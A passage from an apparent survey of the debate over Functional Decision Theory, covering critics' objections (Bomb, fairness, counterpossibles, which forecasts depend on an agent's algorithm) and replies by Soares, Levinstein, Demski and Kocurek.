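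If the simulated agent also sees a bomb, the real agent can't tell whether she is real or simulated. A selfish person might reason that her choice doesn't matter if she is the simulation, but that taking the left box will kill her if she is real, so she should take the right box. Dai concedes that UDT can't give this answer, because it evaluates whole histories of the world and has no way to give special weight to "me". He considers this a real problem for a theory meant for humans, but thinks an AI shouldn't have such values anyway. When another commenter says that even a selfish person would want to bind herself in advance to take the left box, Dai agrees, but he doesn't know how to answer someone who says she never did.

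In June 2026, the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog continued the dispute in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. He rejects the idea that the agent might be the simulation, since she knows that she is conscious and we can stipulate that the simulation isn't. He also describes a case in which everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes a person only if he predicts that she will painfully cut off her own leg thirty years later. Under FDT, she should cut it off if being awake is worth more to her than the leg.

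This case is a stronger objection to FDT than Bomb in one respect, because followers of FDT almost never meet the bomb, but here nearly all of them wake up and lose a leg. Their defence is that they would otherwise have stayed asleep. The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with a leg in place of the $1,000, so someone who thinks the traveller should pay has little reason to reject that defence.

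### What counts as doing better

In Bomb, followers of CDT do better among people who have read the note, but followers of FDT do better on average among everyone the predictor has assessed. The FDT policy also has the higher expected payoff when calculated from beliefs held beforehand. MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between measures like these, sometimes comparing kinds of agent, sometimes average results when someone faces a problem repeatedly, and sometimes expected utility without saying when to calculate it.

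He thinks they are most often asking which theory would bring an agent the most utility over her life if she used it to make decisions. He answers that this depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want his daughter to follow any other theory. He also doubts that a person would do best by calculating what any of these theories recommends, since the calculations are far too long and simple rules of thumb work better.

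Demski prefers to judge expected utility from the prior, meaning the beliefs that define the problem before the agent observes anything. MacAskill objected that this measure has absurd implications. If someone initially thinks she prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tastes both and finds that she prefers hummus, the measure implies, he argued, that she should still choose avocado. Demski answered that the measure applies to policies, and the best policy is to eat whichever she turns out to like. This reply succeeds, and it makes the claim about FDT clearer than it was in the 2017 paper, which, as MacAskill noted, doesn't mention the measure.

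Schwarz would instead compare how the theories do across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. He says selfish followers of CDT generally do better by that test than selfish followers of FDT. He admits he can't prove his test is the right one. He also grants that in a world like ours, purely selfish people might do better over their whole lives by following FDT.

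Soares and Levinstein don't simply go by average payoffs either, as their treatment of the Murder Lesion case shows. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes them bolder but also makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot and always miss, for a payoff of −30. Of those without it, 10% shoot and always hit, for a payoff of 10. Not shooting has a payoff of 0.

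Two-thirds of the people who shoot therefore have the lesion, and shooters average about −16.7. Yet in the version that Soares and Levinstein work through, FDT recommends shooting. In that version, inborn tendencies determine whether some people shoot, and the rest follow FDT's advice. Because this advice doesn't affect who has the lesion, the agent uses the original 20% chance of having it, which gives shooting an expected value of 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2.

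Soares and Levinstein accept that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, and they attribute this to factors that no decision theory's advice can change. That is a reasonable answer, but a few pages earlier they call it irrational that followers of CDT predictably do worse than people who never shoot. A causal theorist could give the same answer in reply, and could also give it about the contents of box B.

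Bentham's Bulldog makes a related mistake when he says followers of EDT do better in the smoking lesion problem because non-smokers are healthier on average. Following EDT doesn't make anyone less likely to have the lesion. If the lesion is equally common among followers of EDT and FDT, both groups are equally healthy, and the followers of EDT have merely given up smoking.

### Fair problems

Nobody claims that FDT does best when someone punishes people for following it, so Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to fair problems. In these, the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour "in the dilemma at hand", which includes what she would do as well as what she does. They call their notion of fairness informal, and MacAskill thinks that saying FDT does best in a class of problems they can't define is a weak argument.

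Schwarz argues that the restriction to fair problems begs the question. A causal theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in box B, which the agent can't affect. An evidential theorist can take "depends" to mean evidential dependence, and then followers of EDT will often do best. Schwarz finds a reading on which followers of FDT do better in the long run in many fair problems, but he thinks it is tailored to FDT.

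Schwarz also describes a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. A demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, so followers of FDT do worse. Yudkowsky and Soares can exclude this case as unfair, because the payoff depends on what the agent would do in a different problem. But Schwarz doesn't see why that should make it unfair, and he finds the case no more far-fetched than the original. He argues that we can't say which disposition does better without knowing which demons exist.

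*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) finds that we can't use average utility to determine which theory is best without further assumptions. CDT does better than EDT if agents have correct models of their situation and their decision theory affects their utility only through the acts it recommends. Taken literally, the second condition seems to exclude Newcomb's problem, where an agent's way of deciding affects the forecast before she acts, so a restriction that sounds neutral can still favour CDT.

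Demski agrees that the 2017 paper "dropped the ball" on fairness. He suggests treating a decision problem as a game for one player, drawn as a tree of chance events and choices. Such a tree can't include a rule that punishes people for their theory, so it can't represent an unfair problem. UDT recommends the complete plan that is best when judged from the start. This gives MacAskill the definition he asked for, but it doesn't answer Schwarz's charge, because causal theorists want each choice to be best at the point where the player makes it, which Demski's standard doesn't require.

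### Acts and character

MacAskill thinks we can keep what is attractive in FDT without its advice about Bomb. He proposes a "global" CDT, which is applied separately to acts, characters, rules and anything else we might evaluate. When people can tell what others are like, the right character to have in a prisoner's dilemma can be a cooperative one, even though defecting is the right act. Global CDT can also recommend becoming someone who would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, even though the payment itself is irrational under the theory.

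Demski replies that the output of an algorithm is one of the things we can evaluate in this way. If a predictor runs the same algorithm, the best output in Bomb is to take the left box. He thinks MacAskill therefore can't deny that FDT does better in some clear sense. That is correct, but MacAskill can accept it and still say the act is wrong. Demski's stronger point, which the 2017 paper also makes, is that CDT often recommends its own replacement. The drawback of MacAskill's view is that a person with the right character will sometimes knowingly do the wrong thing.

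Schwarz would keep CDT and change what the agent wants. A follower of CDT who is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse to pay a blackmailer, and one who cares about her twin will cooperate. If he were designing an agent for a world like ours, he would build a follower of CDT who cares about others. James, the commenter on the blackmail case, objected that this confuses goals with strategies, and that we can't test a decision theory if we are free to change what the agent wants. The objection is fair if the aim is to compare theories for selfish agents, but it doesn't answer Schwarz's point that evolution could have produced cooperative people without making them followers of FDT.

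Bentham's Bulldog relies on the same distinction between acts and dispositions. He accepts that it is better to be someone who won't give in to blackmail, but says that decision theory is about which acts are rational and that how to program an AI is a separate question. In July 2026, a reply to critics of this kind proposed giving up the claim that FDT is a decision theory and treating it as a theory of commitment instead. On this view, people should resolve now, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to bind themselves to do, even when the act itself is irrational.

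The proposal accepts the critics' account of rational acts and still yields almost the same recommendations as FDT. It explains why someone who doesn't think she can affect the past might still pay the driver. But a resolution can't influence a predictor who studied the agent before she made it. The proposal also gives someone who never made the resolution no reason to take the left box after reading the note in Bomb, whereas FDT still recommends taking it.

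## Whether the theory is defined well enough to give verdicts

An agent can follow FDT only if she can work out what else would be different if her decision function gave a different output. In Newcomb's problem this seems easy, since the prediction of her choice would be different but the weather, for example, would not. But Yudkowsky and Soares give no general method for answering such questions, and critics argue that without one it is often unclear what FDT recommends.

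### Supposing the impossible

FDT needs counterpossibles because a fixed function has only one output for each input. If an agent's function gives "one box", asking what would happen if it gave "two boxes" means supposing something logically impossible.

The problem remains if she asks instead what would happen if she used a different function. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant like this, which they call FDT′. A follower of FDT′ works out how well she would do with each decision function on a list, then acts as the best one would. But the predictor has modelled the function she really uses, which searches the list. If she imagines swapping it for another while the forecast stays the same, she loses the link between forecast and choice. To keep the link, she has to imagine that everyone who modelled her real function made forecasts as if it behaved like the new one. She is again supposing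 that a function gives an output it doesn't give.

Ideally, FDT would include an operator that takes any sentence, even a false mathematical one, and updates the agent's beliefs to a scenario where it is true. Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't know how to define one. They instead require the agent to start with a graph of what depends on what, including logical facts, and apply Pearl's "do" operator to that graph. Their formula gives a definite verdict for any graph but doesn't determine which graph is right. Pearl explained how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares say that finding a similar method for other kinds of dependence is "perhaps the largest open problem" for FDT.

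They still consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved claims such as the twin prime conjecture. A follower of FDT needs to answer only a narrow range of questions, such as how a forecast of her act would change, and people already do this fairly well. This is good evidence that useful rules of thumb exist. But mathematicians don't know whether an open conjecture is false, whereas a follower of FDT must evaluate outputs that she may be almost sure her function doesn't give.

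### Schwarz's objections

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz draws the opposite lesson from mathematics. To prove that there is no largest prime, mathematicians suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. They accept that whatever follows from the supposition would be true if the supposition were. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. By this standard, if FDT recommended two boxes in Newcomb's problem, box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars, so an agent can't use the standard to weigh her options.

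Schwarz also doubts that the agent's revised probabilities would still be probabilities. When the agent supposes that her function gives a different output, she should presumably remain certain of basic arithmetic, or she couldn't calculate anything. But basic arithmetic may entail that the function doesn't give that output. If so, she would be certain of the arithmetic and also certain that one of its consequences is false. The standard rules of probability forbid this, since whatever follows from a certainty must also be certain.

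This casts doubt on whether FDT can use a theorem of Joyce's, as Yudkowsky and Soares want. Joyce proved that an agent whose preferences and beliefs obey certain axioms will maximise expected utility, but he left open how she should assess what would happen under each option. Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT merely fills that gap in its own way. Schwarz replies that the theorem requires probabilities to stay coherent under a supposition, and the agent to suppose that she performs the act she is evaluating. FDT seems to break the second requirement in his blackmail case, because if it recommended refusing, there would probably be no threat for her to refuse. Schwarz regards such a theorem as optional, so losing it wouldn't refute FDT, but it would weaken the claim that FDT has the same foundations as CDT.

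Soares's main defence is that every decision theory has to consider impossibilities, since a deterministic agent will take only one of her options. He thinks the question is which impossibilities to imagine. In the dialogue MIRI published in April 2017, he gives the example of an agent who can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, and she would then need a $1,000 hospital visit. Suppose she also knows that she takes the $100 if and only if a ray hits her. A follower of EDT takes the $1, because taking the $100 would mean a net loss of $900. A follower of CDT or FDT takes the $100, which makes the description of the case inconsistent.

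The example shows that an agent can reason well about a scenario that turns out to be contradictory, but it doesn't show that CDT needs counterpossibles. Schwarz points out that a causal theorist who imagines taking one box can also imagine that her decision function outputs "one box". This could have happened, even if earlier events ensured that it didn't. The scenario is contradictory only if its description includes those events, which could have been different. Demski argued that CDT can't avoid the problem because physics is mathematics, but he withdrew the argument after a commenter objected that we can ask how a physical system would develop from a different state.

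### Which forecasts depend on the agent

MacAskill's objections in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* are about how to draw the graph. A predictor can do better than chance without modelling anyone's reasoning. She might go by nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. She might also go by the agent's past behaviour, or paint box A in a colour the agent can't resist. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this. FDT would treat such forecasts as mere correlations and recommend taking two boxes, even though the appeal of taking one was a main motivation for the theory.

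Soares and Levinstein had already accepted this result for the predictor who looks only at eye colour, and several people who replied to MacAskill accepted it for nationality. An English agent can't get the million by leaving $1,000 behind, because the prediction depends only on nationality. Demski likewise suggests that followers of FDT should take one box only in some versions of Newcomb's problem. This is consistent, but MacAskill answers that the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. That is true of the simple argument that people who take one box get rich, since the Scots in his example get rich too.

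The appointment-book example is harder to reconcile with this verdict. Soares and Levinstein say there that Death's choice of city depends on the agent's function "regardless of the means he employs", as long as he is reliable. Taken literally, this would also cover a reliable predictor who goes by eye colour. In a note, they say that an agent can partly work out what depends on her function from her own conditional probabilities. This helps with eye colour, because once she knows that her eyes are blue and that the predictor considers nothing else, her choice gives her no further evidence about the forecast.

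FDT's verdict is less clear when a predictor goes by past behaviour, because the agent's earlier choices may be outputs of the same function in other problems. Schwarz asks whether we can hold those outputs fixed when we suppose that FDT gives different advice in the present problem. If we can't, the agent may have to choose an act in this problem because of the benefits of a different act in another. If we can, a forecast based on her record doesn't depend on her present choice. The 2017 papers don't specify whether to hold the earlier outputs fixed.

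The choice of graph also matters in two of the Damascus paper's own examples. In Psychopath Button, from the philosopher Andy Egan, an agent can kill all psychopaths by pressing a button, but is confident that only a psychopath would press it. She would much rather live among psychopaths than die. If being a psychopath means being disposed to make such choices, then whether she is one depends on her decision function, and under FDT she doesn't press. But Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that psychopathy could instead affect her acts without going through her reasoning. She would then rely on her initial probability of being a psychopath, and might press.

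Murder Lesion, in which a lesion makes people bolder but unable to shoot straight, has a similar problem. A lesion can't change what a fixed function outputs, so Soares and Levinstein had to add details about how the lesion and FDT jointly produce the act. They say the correct answer could be different if the details were filled in another way.

### Discontinuity and sameness of algorithm

MacAskill also argues that tiny physical differences would reverse FDT's advice. Suppose a lesion makes people take one box and also puts money in box B. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose someone examines people for the lesion and fills the box for those who have it. MacAskill presumes that followers of FDT would now take one box, though the only change is that the lesion affects the box through a person. We could also imagine a series of mechanisms, each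 slightly more like a predictor than the last, and FDT's advice would flip at some point in the series.

A commenter who had edited the Damascus paper at MIRI denied that examining people for the lesion makes any difference, since the lesion still doesn't depend on the agent's decision. This fits the verdict about eye colour but doesn't deal with the gradual series. Demski replied that any theory that picks the option with the highest value will sometimes switch its advice because of a tiny change. In ordinary cases, though, the options are almost equally good at the point where the advice switches, whereas in MacAskill's series the advantage of taking one box could jump from −$1,000 to $979,000.

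The manuscript by Soares and Levinstein contains the materials for a better answer, because it lets an agent who is unsure of the graph average over several. If r is her probability that a 99% accurate forecast depends on her function, taking one box is better by:

r × $979,000 − (1 − r) × $1,000

This rises smoothly with r and is positive once r exceeds about 0.1%. But it assumes there is a fact about dependence for her to be unsure of.

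MacAskill denies that there is a fact about which algorithm a physical process runs, independent of how we interpret it. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign when ours wouldn't and omits it when ours would. If the sign means what it means to us, the calculator computes the negative of each sum. If it marks positive numbers, the calculator computes the same function as ours and differs only in notation. The foreign calculator's physical process is the same under both interpretations. He concludes that whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm also depends on how we interpret the outputs.

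One commenter replied that the agent and her simulation only need to correspond in the ways that matter to the problem, so one can output "two-box" and the other "deux boîtes". This is a good answer to the calculator example, because we can tell how to read the output from how the predictor uses it. But it doesn't rule out unwanted correspondences. MacAskill suggests that part of the US economy might happen to match FDT's algorithm under some reading, in which case the agent would have to imagine the economy changing with her choice. Demski agrees that a successful account must avoid this, and calls the problem one of the main obstacles to finding one. He adds that anyone who thinks minds are computations already needs facts about which computations are running.

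MacAskill calls FDT a "promissory note" rather than a new decision theory. Demski replied that, as he understood it, FDT was meant as an umbrella term, so its vagueness was "partly by design". This means that claims about how well followers of FDT do can be tested only for particular versions of it.

### Kocurek's answer

In 2024, the philosopher Alexander Kocurek gave the most direct answer to the counterpossible problem in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. He is a causal theorist, but sets aside whether FDT's advice is correct. He argues that most agents can follow FDT without counterpossibles, and that those that need them can reason with them coherently.

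Kocurek's first argument relies on an ambiguity. "The number of planets could have been nine" is false if it means that the number eight could have been nine, but true if it means that there could have been nine planets. Similarly, "my decision algorithm" can mean the particular function an agent actually uses, or whichever function she would be using in the situation she imagines. On the second reading, she can suppose that her algorithm gives a different output without supposing anything impossible. Schwarz had already suggested something similar. Kocurek argues that, on this reading, functional decision theory still recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, smoking in the smoking lesion problem and staying put in Death in Damascus.

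The reading also suits humans, who rarely know which function describes their decisions. FDT needs counterpossibles only if the agent is certain which function she uses and would stay certain even on the supposition that it gave a different output. Kocurek calls this condition Counterfactual Robustness. He suggests that a person might meet it after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, but that an AI system with access to its own source code is a more plausible case. Such systems were the original motivation for FDT, so the problem remains in the cases FDT was mainly meant to handle.

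Kocurek's reading avoids the argument against FDT′ if the agent imagines having always had a different function, since a predictor who studied her would then have studied that function. But the reading seems to fail when two agents arrive at the same function independently, like calculators built by humans and aliens. If one agent had used a different function, the other would still have used the original one. In a prisoner's dilemma between them, this version of FDT would apparently recommend defecting, which Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't accept.

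For agents who need counterpossibles, Kocurek points to several existing accounts. Some use impossible worlds, where a contradiction can be true without everything else being true. This would answer Schwarz's objection that everything follows from a contradiction. To answer the objection about probability, Kocurek distinguishes the agent's logical vocabulary from the theorist's. Suppose an agent imagines that "A and not A" is true and gives it a probability of 1. If "not" has its usual meaning, she breaks the rule that the probabilities of A and not A add up to 1. But if "not" means something else within her supposition, a theorist can describe the same state of mind in standard terms and give the real contradiction a probability of 0.

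This shows that an agent can suppose something impossible without her probabilities becoming incoherent. But it doesn't restore Joyce's theorem, because she may still suppose that FDT recommends an act without supposing that she performs it.

Kocurek also proposes a way to test counterpossibles. The agent looks for alternative interpretations of her words that make the supposition true, and checks whether the conclusion is also true under them. He admits that this isn't a complete theory, since there are a vast number of interpretations and which ones are reasonable depends on the context. In Newcomb's problem, the agent needs a reason to consider interpretations where her function outputs "two boxes" and box B is empty, rather than ones where the box is full. Kocurek suggests that AI systems might learn which graphs earn them the most utility. Their designers would first have to decide how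 to measure success, which is in dispute.

### Other formal work

MacDermott and colleagues define FDT more precisely for exact copies. Their graphs contain a separate variable for the agent's decision rule, and a follower of FDT sets that variable instead of her act. They point out that a causal model must specify what it means to intervene on each variable. If two agents share the same source code, changing "the agent's rule" could mean changing what the code does in her case alone or, as in FDT, wherever it runs. For CDT, they describe how one could in principle estimate the effects of an act by randomly assigning acts to similar agents. FDT has no obvious equivalent, because nobody can assign a mathematical function a random output.

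MIRI researchers have also worked on simplified models. Demski cites modal UDT, in which a deterministic agent treats different acts as possible based on what it can prove. He also thinks logical induction answers much of the objection about probability, because it doesn't require certainty about everything that known facts entail. So far, though, logical induction has produced only a conditional that is closer to EDT's than to the one FDT needs.

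Another model, reflective oracles, deals with agents who predict each other. In the 2017 dialogue, Soares says that such agents can get stuck in a loop, each modelling the other's model of her. The oracles are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracles, and they guarantee that stable beliefs exist. But the paper that introduced this solution used CDT, partly because MIRI had no general algorithm for logical counterfactuals.

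More recently, *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* uses equations that describe causes as a common mathematical language for comparing decision theories. It also proposes its own theory, in which agents choose the act that would give them the most utility according to their subjective model.

The hardest case for all these approaches is a predictor with only a rough idea of how the agent thinks. Soares and Levinstein say that the forecast should still vary with the agent's output if the predictor runs "a decent but imperfect approximation" of her. They acknowledge that this requires a theory of how similar two algorithms must be, which they don't have. Most people who predict human choices have only a rough idea of how the chooser thinks, so FDT's advice for dealing with them still depends on the user's judgement of what would change if the agent's output were different.
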